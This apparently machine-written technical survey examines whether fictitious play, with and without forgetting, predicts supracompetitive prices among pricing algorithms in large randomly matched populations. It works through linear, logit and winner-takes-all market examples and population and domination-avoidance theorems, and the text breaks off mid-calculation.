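# Forgetful fictitious play in large populations as a predictor of tacit collusion among pricing algorithms

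## Fictitious play, tacit collusion and the markets used to study them

Fictitious play is a learning rule from game theory. A player who follows it uses how often opponents have chosen each action to forecast what they will do next, then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. George Brown introduced the rule in 1951 as something a player could work through alone, by introspection. According to *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), this is why it is called "fictitious".

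In the economics of competition, tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices high without communicating, because each expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Research on fictitious play and research on tacit collusion became connected when firms began to use software to set prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simulated pricing algorithms, each learning by trial and error, settled on prices well above the competitive level without being instructed to.

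The question is whether fictitious play predicts such prices when a large population of sellers uses it, and whether the prediction changes when sellers forget old observations. *Learning by Fictitious Play in Large Populations* (Perepelitsa, 2019) provides the population model, an equation for how beliefs spread and move when many agents meet in random pairs. The model covers games in general, not pricing specifically. No published experiment appears to have varied the rate of forgetting in a large, randomly matched population of sellers, so an answer has to combine theorems, simulations (mostly of two-seller markets) and some inference between them.

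### Best responses and beliefs

A market with linear demand is the easiest place to see the rule at work. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, use one with two sellers and no production costs. A seller who posts price p while the rival posts p′ sells

q = A − Bp + Cp′, with A = B = 1 and C = 0.7.

Profit is p(1 − p + 0.7p′). For a given p′, the seller's best response is the price that maximizes profit, p = (1 + 0.7p′)/2. The best response is 1.06 when the rival charges 1.60 and 0.78 when the rival charges 0.80.

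In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so nobody gains by changing alone. Setting p = p′ in the formula gives a Nash price of 1/1.3, or about 0.77. Research on algorithmic pricing uses this one-round Nash price as its competitive baseline (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*). If the two sellers acted as one firm, they would charge more, because their joint profit peaks at a price of 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

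A seller using fictitious play has to forecast p′. Suppose the rival posts 1.60, then 1.60 again, then 0.80. After the first round, the seller has observed only 1.60, so its forecast puts all the probability there and it posts 1.06. The second round changes nothing. After the third, the forecast is two-thirds on 1.60 and one-third on 0.80. In this market the forecast affects expected profit only through its average, now 1.33, so the seller posts 0.97, a cut of only 0.09 after the rival halved its price.

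The forecast assumes that the rival draws its price from a fixed distribution, which is usually false, for example when the rival is also learning. *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play* (Smyrnakis and Leslie, 2011) lists some good properties that the rule still has. Any steady state of fictitious play is a Nash equilibrium. If players reach a strict equilibrium, where any change of action by one player lowers that player's payoff, they stay there. Beliefs converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in games that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating actions that do worse than another whatever the opponent does. In some other games, beliefs never converge. In Lloyd Shapley's example, play follows a cycle whose period keeps growing.

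Forgetting changes the weights in the record. Let each new observation shrink the weight of every older one by a retention factor ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the three prices in the example carry weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so 1.60 now holds 0.75 of a total of 1.75. The same three rounds then lead to quite different prices:

| Retention factor ρ | Forecast probability of 1.60 | Average forecast price | Seller's next price |
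|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing forgotten) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| 0 (last price only) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Fictitious play with ρ below 1 is called weighted fictitious play. The total weight in the record levels off at 1/(1 − ρ), which is 10 observations for ρ = 0.9. Without forgetting, the total keeps growing, so each new observation moves the forecast less than the one before. Cho and Williams explain that equal weights suit a firm that believes its rival's strategy is fixed, while constant forgetting suits one that believes the strategy drifts. Their simulations mostly use a constant update of 0.01, equivalent to ρ = 0.99 and a memory of about 100 rounds.

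Perepelitsa uses a memory factor μ, related to the retention factor ρ by ρ = 1 − μh, where h is the size of one update. Despite the name, a larger memory factor means a shorter memory, and nothing is forgotten when μ = 0.

### Weight on the past and patience about the future

An agent's patience, usually written δ, is the weight it gives to future profits, so a profit one round ahead counts δ times as much as the same profit today. Papers use the word "discount" for both patience and the retention factor. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, run weighted fictitious play with a discount of 0.9, which is a retention factor applied to the rival's past prices. The discount factor of 0.95 in Calvano and colleagues is patience. Their algorithms also have state memory, meaning that an algorithm's price may depend on both sellers' prices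 in the previous round. An algorithm can have any combination of a retention factor, patience and state memory.

The linear market shows what patience does. When both sellers charge 1.67, each earns 0.83 a round. The best response to 1.67 is 1.08, which earns 1.17 in the round when the rival has not yet reacted. Now suppose the rival answers any cut by charging 0.77 for ever, after which each seller earns 0.59. Holding the high price is worthwhile if

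0.83/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.17 + 0.59δ/(1 − δ),

which works out at δ of roughly 0.58 or more. Calvano and colleagues put the corresponding threshold at about 0.4 in their own market.

A fictitious-play seller never makes this calculation, whatever its retention factor. It uses the record only to forecast the rival's next price, which it treats as unaffected by its own. After seeing 1.67 for a thousand rounds, it would post 1.08 even with perfect recall. Nisan and Zerah (2026) say in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that a broad class of learning rules, including fictitious play, fails the "Marshmallow test", named after the experiment in which children could earn a second sweet by not eating the first. Such rules cannot choose an action that looks bad in the short term, even if it would bring a larger reward later.

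### High prices and collusion

A supracompetitive price is a lasting price above the one-round Nash price, whatever the cause. Collusion in the strict sense, as the economist Joseph Harrington defines it, also requires strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. It is tacit when the firms manage this without communicating. Calvano and colleagues adopt this definition, partly because it separates high prices that an optimising firm would maintain from those that result from a failure to optimise.

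Collusion is often defined more loosely. The OECD describes tacit collusion as coordination that competitors maintain by recognising their mutual interdependence, and Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner count as algorithmic collusion any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being programmed to. This looser usage is reasonable for discussing harm to buyers, who pay the same however collusion is defined. But because it counts any high price from such algorithms as collusion, it makes it impossible to ask the question about fictitious play, which is whether prices can be high under a rule that contains no punishments.

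Algorithms can keep prices high even when they cannot punish a rival. In 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak simulated firms that choose quantities, where producing less means a higher price. Some of their algorithms were short-sighted and had no memory of past actions, so they could neither punish a rival nor respond to the threat of punishment. Calvano and colleagues point out that these algorithms restricted output even more than the far-sighted ones did. Cho and Williams removed every route to collusion they could think of. Their two firms do not communicate, maximise only the current round's profit and know nothing of each other's algorithms. Prices in the simulated market still rise repeatedly from about 0.77 to near 1.67.

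A price path is not much safer than a price level as evidence of collusion, because a rival's price cut can look like punishment for an earlier cut even when it is not. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, took 1,024 pairs of trained algorithms and forced one member of each pair to raise its price instead of cutting it. In 960 pairs the rival still cut its price. Distinguishing collusion from behavior that resembles it requires examining the pricing rules themselves to see whether the response to a cut makes cutting unprofitable.

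### Two meanings of "independently trained"

When reports say that independently trained algorithms charge high prices, "independently trained" is ambiguous. It usually means that the algorithms learn separately in the same market, with each updating its own rule from its own observations and treating the rival as part of the environment. Computer scientists call this independent learning. The training is still partly joint, because each algorithm's data come from the other's behaviour.

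The phrase can also describe algorithms that trained with different partners in separate runs and met only afterwards. This difference may greatly affect prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (joint-profit). Algorithms facing the partner they had trained with averaged 0.67. When the researchers froze the same algorithms and randomly matched them with others from different runs, the average fell to 0.13.

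Agents in the population model keep learning throughout, as in the first arrangement, but they meet a new opponent almost every time they play, so the model matches neither arrangement exactly.

### Two more markets and a price index

Most simulations use logit demand, a smooth formula for how buyers divide between similar products. In the standard two-seller version a seller's share of buyers is

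q = e^((2 − p)/θ) / (e^((2 − p)/θ) + e^((2 − p′)/θ) + 1),

where the 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. The scale parameter θ is 0.25. (Most papers write it as μ, which would collide with the memory factor.) The smaller it is, the more buyers switch over a small price difference. Each unit costs 1 to produce, and the Nash price of about 1.473 lies above cost because the products are not perfect substitutes. The joint-profit price is about 1.925.

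In a winner-takes-all market, the goods are identical and the cheapest seller serves everyone, with tied sellers splitting the demand. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues set cost at 0.10 and the most that buyers will pay at 0.36, with 1,000 units of demand and 21 permitted prices in steps of 0.013. Joint profit is highest at the maximum price, 0.36. If prices could vary continuously, the only equilibrium would be to charge cost, since a rival could profit by slightly undercutting any higher price. With this grid, two sellers tied at k steps above cost earn 6.5k each, while undercutting by one step earns 13(k − 1), so undercutting raises profit only when k is greater than 2. The equilibrium prices are therefore 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126.

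A seller in this market cannot work out its best response from the rival's average price alone. Suppose it thinks the rival is equally likely to charge 0.36 or 0.113. The average is about 0.24, and a price just below that, 0.230, earns an expected 65. The best response is 0.347, which undercuts only the higher of the two prices but earns an expected 123.5. Fictitious play therefore needs the full distribution of past prices here, whereas the mean was enough in the linear market.

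| Market | Cost | Competitive (Nash) price | Joint-profit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 1.473 | 1.925 |
| Winner-takes-all, 21 prices | 0.10 | 0.100, 0.113 or 0.126 | 0.36 |
| Linear | 0 | 0.77 | 1.67 |

Prices from different markets become comparable through a price index,

Δ = (price − competitive price) / (joint-profit price − competitive price).

For example, *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports an average price of 1.6461 in the logit market, which gives Δ = 0.38. Δ can exceed 1 in this market because sellers can charge more than the joint-profit price. In the winner-takes-all market, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues measure Δ from cost, so even the highest equilibrium price, 0.126, gives Δ = 0.10.

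Calvano and colleagues use the same symbol for an index computed from profits instead of prices, and the two indices usually differ. If both logit sellers charge halfway between the benchmarks, the price index is 0.50 but the profit index is 0.71, because profit flattens out near its peak. The price index of 0.67 for trained partners in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso corresponds to a profit index of about 0.86. Calvano and colleagues report an average of 0.85 for their main experiment, so the two studies agree much more closely than a direct comparison of 0.67 with 0.85 would suggest.

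Small positive values in either version may not reflect collusion. The 15 prices available to the algorithms in Calvano and colleagues do not include the exact Nash price, and sellers who settle on the nearest permitted price above it have a profit figure of about 0.12.

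## How beliefs evolve in a large population, with and without forgetting

Two sellers who face only each other each keep a record of one rival's actions, whereas agents in a large population keep meeting strangers and record the actions of many opponents. These agents' beliefs differ because they have met different opponents, so Perepelitsa tracks the distribution of records across the population. The model applies to symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same list of actions and face the same payoffs.

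### Random pairing and private records

An agent's record holds a weighted count for each action that an opponent might take, and a count's share of the total is the agent's belief in that action. One step of the process goes as follows:

1. Chance picks two of the N agents.
2. Each of the two plays the best response to its own belief.
3. Each sees the other's action, which nobody else learns.
4. Each multiplies every count in its record by 1 − μh, then adds h to the count for the action it has just seen.

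The retention factor is ρ = 1 − μh, so the effective memory is 1/(1 − ρ) = 1/(μh) observations. Each observation enters with weight h, so the total count levels off at 1/μ.

Time t advances by 2h/N with each game. Each game involves two agents, so an agent plays about 1/h rounds per unit of t. With h = 0.001 and μ = 1, an agent plays about 1,000 rounds per unit of t, ρ is 0.999, and the effective memory is also 1,000 rounds.

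### From random meetings to one equation

What an agent sees depends on its opponent's record. To know how the distribution of single records f(x, t) will change, one therefore needs the joint distribution of pairs, g(x, y, t), which gives the density of pairs in which one agent has record x and the other has record y. Perepelitsa removes this complication by assuming that the two records are independent:

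g(x, y, t) = f(x, t) f(y, t).

An agent's own record then carries no information about its next opponent. Whatever the agent has seen before, its chance of meeting action i is simply the share of the population now playing i. Call that share bᵢ(t). In one round, the agent's count for action i changes on average by h(bᵢ − μxᵢ), and with 1/h rounds per unit of t it changes at the rate bᵢ − μxᵢ. For a large population and small updates, this gives

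∂f/∂t + div(uf) = 0, with u(x, t) = b(t) − μx.

Here f(x, t) is the density of agents whose record is x at time t, and ∂f/∂t is its rate of change. The velocity u is the direction and speed at which a record at x moves. The term div(uf) is the net rate at which agents leave the neighbourhood of x, so the equation means that agents change their records but never appear or vanish. The vector b(t) is the mean best response, the average over f of what each agent plays given its belief. Because b depends on f, each agent's learning affects what the others learn.

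Perepelitsa tests the equation on a game in which players choose L or R and earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. The best response is the action the agent has seen less. The simulation has 1,000 agents, h = 0.001 and μ = 0. The initial records are spread evenly over a square, with L counts between 0 and 1 and R counts between 3 and 4.

With μ = 0 every record has the same velocity, so the square moves without changing shape and only its centre needs calculating. At first everyone has seen more R than L and plays L, which raises all the L counts. After 2 units of t, the first agents have seen more L than R and switch. Let d be the R count minus the L count at the centre. While d is between 0 and 1, a share (1 − d)²/2 of the population plays R, and d shrinks at rate d(2 − d), which soon brings it close to zero. The predicted centre at t = 20 is (12.001, 12.001). Half the agents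 then play each action, as in the game's Nash equilibrium.

The simulated records lay close to the predicted square. Randomness in whom an agent meets and how often adds a standard deviation of about 0.1 to each count by then, enough to blur the edges of a square one unit wide but not to move it. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the number of games, but its time scale implies ten million, or 20,000 rounds per agent. The simulation is a single run of a two-action game without forgetting, and Perepelitsa reports no simulation with μ above 0.

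### Forgetting as a change of speed

Take two agents with records x and y. Both face the same b(t), which cancels when one subtracts their velocities:

d(x − y)/dt = −μ(x − y).

If μ is above 0, the difference between counts shrinks as e^(−μt), and all records converge to one moving point whose total count approaches 1/μ. If μ is 0, the difference between counts stays fixed while each record's total grows by 1 per unit of t, so the difference between beliefs shrinks on the order of 1/t.

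An agent's belief z is its record divided by its total count W. The velocity equation implies

dz/dt = (b − z)/W.

Beliefs move toward what the population is now playing, and they move more slowly when the record of past play is heavier. The forgetting rate μ does not appear explicitly in the equation, as Perepelitsa notes for the average belief. It affects beliefs through the record's weight W, which settles at 1/μ if agents forget and grows like t if they don't. When all agents hold nearly the same belief, b becomes the best response to that belief and the equation reduces to best-response dynamics, which Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui proposed in 1991.

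In the mean-field limit, the belief equation also implies that forgetting changes how quickly a population learns but not the path its beliefs follow, provided that all agents start with the same total count. Perepelitsa does not draw this conclusion. With equal starting counts, W is the same for everyone at each moment, and measuring time by a clock τ that advances by dt/W turns the equation into dz/dτ = b − z, whatever the value of μ. Two populations that start with the same beliefs, one forgetful and one not, therefore pass through the same distributions of beliefs in the same order. The forgetful one does so at a steady rate μ, while the other slows down as 1/t. This difference matters if the path is a cycle, because speed determines how long the population spends in each phase.

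Forgetting can make beliefs change much faster. If an agent has observed action A ten times and then meets only B, its belief in A takes 90 rounds to fall to 10% and 990 rounds to fall to 1% without forgetting. With ρ = 0.9, it reaches those levels in 22 and 44 rounds.

Forgetting has this neutral effect because it multiplies all counts by the same factor, so the belief stays the same until a new observation arrives. Other learning rules lack this property. *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (Perepelitsa, 2019) applies the same memory factor to agents who record the payoffs of their own actions and choose each action with probability proportional to its record. In this model, forgetting pulls each record toward a default level. If the defaults are zero and one action is always best, all agents learn to play it, and they learn faster when μ is larger. If the defaults are positive, agents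 keep mixing even when one action is always best.

### Where beliefs settle

Perepelitsa's convergence theorem concerns symmetric games with two actions in which each action is the best reply to the other. If the initial distribution of records is smooth and confined to a bounded region where both counts are positive, the average belief and the mean best response under the equation both converge to the game's unique mixed Nash equilibrium, in which players randomise. The proof extends the argument for the matching game above, which sets μ = 0.

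A separate argument covers μ above 0. Once the records have come together, the common belief follows best-response dynamics. Josef Hofbauer had already shown that these dynamics reach a unique Nash equilibrium when the population's average payoff is a strictly concave function of its mix of actions, as it is in every game in the theorem. If instead one action is best whatever the opponent does, beliefs in a forgetful population concentrate on that action.

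Coordination games, in which players gain by matching, fail the concavity condition and have several equilibria. *The Best of Both Worlds in Network Population Games* (Hu, Soh and Piliouras, 2023) shows that the initial spread of beliefs can then determine which one the agents reach. It models a network of populations whose agents use smooth fictitious play, choosing actions with higher expected payoffs more often but not always choosing the best one. Agents forget nothing, and everyone in a population sees the same data, the average play of each neighbouring population. The distribution of beliefs obeys an equation of the same type as Perepelitsa's. The variance of beliefs after time t is ((λ + 1)/(λ + t + 1))² times the initial variance, where λ is the weight of the initial record. It shrinks this way in every game, even when agents have no incentive to agree.

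Hu and colleagues use a stag hunt between two populations as their coordination example. Two players who both hunt stag earn 4 each, and two who both hunt hare earn 1 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns 2 and the stag hunter earns nothing. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice if more than a third of opponents do so. They start both populations with an average belief of 0.7 that opponents will hunt hare. The populations end up hunting stag when the initial variance of beliefs is 0.01, but hare when it is about 0.0005.

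A calculation with exact best responses shows why. With the wide spread, 35% of agents initially believe that stag is common enough to be worth hunting, which is just above the one-third threshold. With the narrow spread, only 7% do. Early disagreement may therefore still affect the outcome after beliefs have become identical. Since the belief equation does not contain μ when time is measured by τ, a forgetful population with the same initial beliefs and equal total counts would select the same equilibrium.

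### Short memories and the missing noise

The equation describes only the average movement of a record. Each agent meets particular opponents, and Perepelitsa's next approximation includes the resulting scatter:

∂f/∂t + div(uf) − h Σ ∂²(dᵢⱼ f)/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = 0.

The coefficients dᵢⱼ measure how strongly chance meetings spread the counts for actions i and j. The term containing them is left out of the main equation because it is multiplied by h. When it is included, beliefs in a forgetful population no longer converge to a single point. They settle into a lasting spread around the equilibrium, with variance proportional to h.

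The size of the cloud depends on the effective memory. If a share b of opponents plays an action, an agent's belief in that action has a variance of b(1 − b)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) once the agent's initial record has faded. The last column of the table gives the corresponding standard deviation when opponents split evenly between two actions.

| Retention factor ρ | μh | Effective memory (observations) | Rounds until an observation loses half its weight | Standard deviation of a belief |
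|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | unlimited | never | tends to 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.29 |

Perepelitsa's limit keeps μ fixed while h goes to 0, so the memory 1/(μh) grows without bound. The equation therefore describes agents who forget slowly, even when μ is above 0. In a population with ρ = 0.9, beliefs are too scattered to be represented by a single moving point.

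Scatter in beliefs can also shift average behaviour. Consider a game in which playing A against B earns 4, playing B against A earns 1, and matching earns nothing. In the Nash equilibrium 80% of the population plays A, and an agent prefers A whenever it believes that fewer than 80% of opponents do. If agents remember only their last opponent (ρ = 0), each plays A after meeting B and B after meeting A, and under Perepelitsa's pairing the share playing A settles at 50% whatever the payoffs. If observations are treated as independent and beliefs as close to normally distributed, a rough calculation gives a share of about 73% for ρ = 0.9 and 78% for ρ = 0.99. In this game, the rule that forgetting changes only speed therefore holds well for memories of a hundred rounds or more, but fails for memories of a few rounds.

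The timing of play matters too. Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play*, consider agents who all play in every round, with new random partners. The game rewards mismatching, and each agent responds only to its last observation. If k agents play A in one round, k agents play B in the next, and the population alternates in this way for ever. Perepelitsa warns in the companion paper that the long-run behaviour of such an equation can differ from that of the random process it approximates.

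### Fictitious play in mean-field games

A different literature applies fictitious play to mean-field games, in which very many small agents each plan a course of action over time and care about the distribution of everyone else. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo, 2015) introduced the method to these games, using the example of commuters who forecast traffic, choose a route and revise their forecast the next day. All players see the same past and share one belief, the plain average of the traffic so far, so there is no spread of beliefs to track. No player meets a particular opponent. The paper proves convergence for potential games, in which a single function captures every player's incentives.

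The procedure has since served mainly as a way to compute equilibria. In *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, Guo and Laurière (2026) describe a loop that computes the best response to the average distribution, finds the distribution that would result if everyone adopted that response, and mixes it into the average with weight 1/(k + 1) at iteration k. These iterations need not correspond to rounds that agents actually play. In *Learning controls in mean field games*, Meynard (2026) still studies the behavioural question of how an equilibrium forms among agents who know nothing about the population, and proves convergence for a wide class of potential games, even when random shocks affect all agents at once.

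The weight on the newest iteration plays the part of forgetting. A constant weight α corresponds exactly to a retention factor of 1 − α. Guo and Laurière analyse it in a congestion game with two actions, each of which pays less as more agents choose it, and with smoothed responses. Let K be the steepest slope of the response, meaning the largest change in the share choosing an action per unit change in the belief. The procedure converges if

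α < 2/(1 + K).

For K = 3.5 the limit is 0.44, so the memory must be at least 2.25 iterations. If the two actions are otherwise equally attractive, a shorter memory makes the population overshoot the even split and swing from one side to the other. When agents prefer to follow the crowd and K is above 1, no constant weight makes the even split stable.

Results on convergence speed come from models in which the weight on new play declines over time. Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, measure distance from equilibrium by exploitability, the amount one agent could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else's play stays the same. For games where crowding lowers rewards, they prove that exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/t in a continuous-time version that weights all past play equally. Learning slows in the same way in Perepelitsa's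 population with μ = 0. Bonnans, Lavigne and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games*, use a milder form of forgetting, with a weight of 2/(k + 2) at iteration k, which favours recent iterations without fixing a memory length. They prove that the potential function approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/k.

### What the independence assumption excludes

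Perepelitsa considers it reasonable to assume independence in a large population because the same two agents rarely meet. In the 1,000-agent simulation, a given pair meets about 20 times in 20,000 rounds. He says this assumption excludes any correlation or coordination between players.

In the game that rewards mismatching, the same learning rule can lead to the same beliefs but very different payoffs, depending on whether players' records are correlated. In an example by Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps, two players who face only each other both play L, then both play R, and keep switching together. Each player's record approaches an even split, which is the Nash belief, yet they match every time and earn nothing. In Perepelitsa's population, beliefs also approach an even split, but about half of all meetings are mismatches and pay 1. The payoffs differ because the two players' records move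 in step and g is no longer the product of two independent distributions.

The number of agents needed for private records to converge on one belief depends on how sharply the agents respond. Fudenberg and Takahashi prove that, under smoothed fictitious play without forgetting, differences in belief disappear if the number of agents exceeds K + 1, where K measures the sharpness of their responses. In simulations of the mismatching game with K = 3.5, the median gap between the most different beliefs after 10,000 games was 0.46 with three agents and 0.24 with four. With five or more agents, where the theorem predicts agreement, the gap was smaller but closed slowly. Exact best responses correspond to an unlimited K, so the theorem does not guarantee agreement in any finite population of the kind Perepelitsa models.

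Independence also removes an agent's influence over its future opponents. Fudenberg and Takahashi defend this feature for large populations, arguing that an agent will not soon meet the same partner again, or anyone who has met that partner, so the discounted value of influencing others is small. Their argument requires the population to be large relative to the agents' patience. In Perepelitsa's limit the influence is exactly zero, because b(t) alone determines what an agent will meet next and one agent's action has no effect on b(t). A seller there cannot provoke retaliation by cutting its price, whatever the value of μ.

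## What the population model predicts for prices

Sellers in Perepelitsa's population face no retaliation, so a seller would charge a high price only if it were the best response to the seller's beliefs about other sellers. With linear or logit demand, repeated best responses lead back to the competitive price whether or not sellers forget, though memory affects how long this takes.

### A choice between two prices

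Suppose that sellers in the linear market can charge only the joint-profit price, 1.67, or the Nash price, 0.77. The demand formula from Cho and Williams gives these profits per round, with demand cut off at zero where the formula makes it negative:

| | Rival charges 1.67 | Rival charges 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.67 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Seller charges 0.77 | 1.07 | 0.59 |

The low price earns more in both columns. If a seller believes that its next rival will charge 1.67 with probability z, the low price has an expected advantage of 0.59 − 0.35z, which is at least 0.24. The low price is therefore best under every belief, even though both sellers would earn more if both charged 1.67 than if both charged the low price.

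Suppose every seller starts with a count of 9 for the high price, 1.67, and 1 for the low price, 0.77. Each thinks the next rival is 90% likely to charge 1.67 but charges 0.77 anyway, so nobody observes a high price. If μ = 0, the count for the high price stays at 9 while the total grows, so each seller's estimated probability of a high price is 9/(10 + t), which falls to 10% at t = 80. If μ = 0.1, the total stays at 10 and the estimate is 0.9e^(−0.1t), which falls to 10% at about t = 22. With h = 0.001, those times correspond to 80,000 and about 22,000 rounds per seller.

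Beliefs concentrate on the low price, as Perepelitsa's result for forgetful populations implies. Without forgetting, they also concentrate there, but later. In both cases, buyers pay 0.77 from the first round. Memory can affect prices only if the best response depends on the belief, which requires more prices to choose from.

### A full range of prices

Sellers can now charge any price from 0.50 to 1.67. They charge more when they expect rivals to charge more, but their best response to an average forecast of m is 0.5 + 0.35m, so they raise their own prices by only 35% of the expected increase.

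Repeatedly eliminating dominated prices makes this argument general. One price strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the rival charges. The best response to a rival price of 1.67 is 1.08. If the rival charges no more than 1.67, a seller's profit peaks at or below 1.08, so 1.08 strictly dominates every higher price. Similarly, 0.675 strictly dominates every lower price. If both sellers drop the dominated prices, each faces a rival price between 0.675 and 1.08, and the same reasoning eliminates more prices. The logit market works the same way, though its best responses require numerical calculation.

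| Rounds of elimination | Surviving prices, linear market | Surviving prices, logit market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 1.67 | 1.00 to 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.68 to 1.08 | 1.32 to 1.66 |
| 2 | 0.74 to 0.88 | 1.41 to 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 1.45 to 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.77 to 0.78 | 1.46 to 1.49 |

A fictitious-play seller never charges a strictly dominated price. Some other price earns more against every possible rival price, so it also earns more on average, whatever weights the seller's record gives those rival prices. The first round of elimination of dominated prices therefore takes effect immediately.

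Later rounds take time because old prices must first lose weight in the sellers' records. For example, a price of 1.00 is a best response only if the average forecast is 1.43, and a seller can hold that forecast only while its record still contains many prices above 1.08. Sellers no longer charge those prices, so their share of the record declines. Without forgetting, the record's total weight must grow tenfold before old observations lose nine-tenths of their share. With forgetting, the same loss takes about 2.3/μ units of time at every stage.

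Perepelitsa doesn't apply his equation to a range of prices, but in the linear market the extension is simple. The average best response depends only on the average forecast M, so if all sellers' records have the same total count W,

dM/dt = (0.5 − 0.65M)/W.

Suppose the forecasts initially average 1.67 and W starts at 10. The average price is then 0.769 + 0.314(10/(10 + t))^0.65 without forgetting and 0.769 + 0.314e^(−0.065t) with forgetting at μ = 0.1.

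| Time t | Average price, μ = 0 | Average price, μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Forgetting therefore lowers prices during the transition. After 50 units of time, sellers who forget nothing still charge about 13% above the Nash price, while forgetful sellers charge less than 2% above it.

Scattered beliefs do not bias the average price in the linear market, because a forecast that is too high raises the price by as much as an equally large underestimate lowers it. The average price approaches 0.77 even if sellers remember only their last rival's price. In the mismatching game of the previous section, short memories moved average play away from equilibrium because agents switched abruptly between actions.

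Cho and Williams's simulations provide a check with two sellers. In one version of their model, each firm treats the rival's price as a constant and estimates it from past prices. In this market that amounts to fictitious play, usually with ρ = 0.99. The estimates fluctuate slightly around the Nash price, without the repeated climbs towards 1.67 seen in their full model. Those climbs occur only when firms also estimate how the rival's price moves with their own.

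### Where the argument holds

In 1990, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts identified a large class of price games in which elimination removes prices from both the top and the bottom of the range. The lowest and highest prices that survive are both Nash equilibrium prices, so if the game has only one equilibrium, no other price survives. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) explains that the class includes games in which each firm's demand becomes less sensitive to its own price when competitors charge more. Linear and logit demand have this property and produce only one equilibrium.

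*Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1991) connects the iterated elimination of dominated strategies to learning. Its adaptive learners eventually play near-best responses to beliefs that put almost no weight on actions opponents stopped using long ago. In price games with linear or logit demand, such learners converge to the Nash equilibrium. Ordinary fictitious play is adaptive in this sense. Forgetting only helps a seller meet the condition, because an observation k rounds old keeps just ρᵏ of its original weight.

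The winner-takes-all market is outside this class. Charging the maximum price there, 0.36, earns less than charging 0.347 if the rival charges either of those prices, but both earn nothing if the rival charges less than 0.347. No single price strictly dominates 0.36, though a random mixture of prices can if the list of permitted prices excludes cost. Charging 0.347 nine times in ten and 0.113 otherwise earns more than charging 0.36 against every rival price from 0.113 upwards. Repeating the step with similar mixtures removes every price above 0.126.

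If sellers may also charge exactly cost, 0.10, no price is strictly dominated, even by a mixture of other prices. Every price earns zero profit against a rival that charges 0.10, so a seller certain that its rival will do so has no reason to prefer 0.10 to 0.36.

### A theorem for domination-avoiding learners

Nisan and Zerah prove a similar result for a finite list of prices and a wider range of learning rules. They call a price empirically dominated if some other price would have earned more in all but a small fraction η of past rounds. An agent is domination-avoiding if, whatever its opponents do, the long-run share of rounds in which it charges such prices is small and approaches zero as η does.

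If all players in a finite game satisfy this condition, the share of rounds in which they play actions that repeated elimination would remove tends to zero. The proof follows the elimination step by step. Players first abandon any action that is worse than some other action whatever their opponents do. Actions that made sense only against the abandoned ones then do worse than an alternative in almost every round, so players abandon them too. The theorem covers only elimination by a single better action, not by a mixture of actions.

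For two sellers in the logit market, Nisan and Zerah show that no price more than two grid steps from the Nash price survives elimination if the list includes the Nash price or prices on both sides of it. With 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.473 to 1.925, two steps correspond to a price index of 0.14. The trained partners studied by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso averaged an index of 0.67, which domination-avoiding sellers could not sustain on such a grid. The theorem doesn't cover how quickly prices fall.

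Nisan and Zerah show that ordinary fictitious play is domination-avoiding, since an action that has almost always done worse cannot be the best response to the record of past play. Adding state memory does not change this, because an agent that runs a separate copy of a domination-avoiding rule for each of finitely many recent price histories is still domination-avoiding. The theorem can fail to cover the algorithms in Calvano and colleagues because their objective includes future profits, rather than because of their state memory.

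### Whether forgetting breaks the theorem

The proof for ordinary fictitious play relies on averages over the whole past. Nisan and Zerah classify the rule as mean-based, meaning that it almost never chooses an action whose average payoff so far is clearly lower than another's. Forgetful fictitious play is not mean-based. With ρ = 0.9, the seller may choose a price that did worse for 900 rounds and better for the next 50, although its average over all 950 rounds is still much lower.

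No published proof appears to cover a fixed ρ below 1, but a short calculation suggests that the rule is nevertheless domination-avoiding. Let price A do worse than price B in almost every round, losing at least g each time. In the exceptional rounds, A gains at most G over B. At most, the seller's weighted record can favour A by G/(1 − ρ), which would require every past round to have been exceptional. After k further rounds without an exception, A's advantage is no more than

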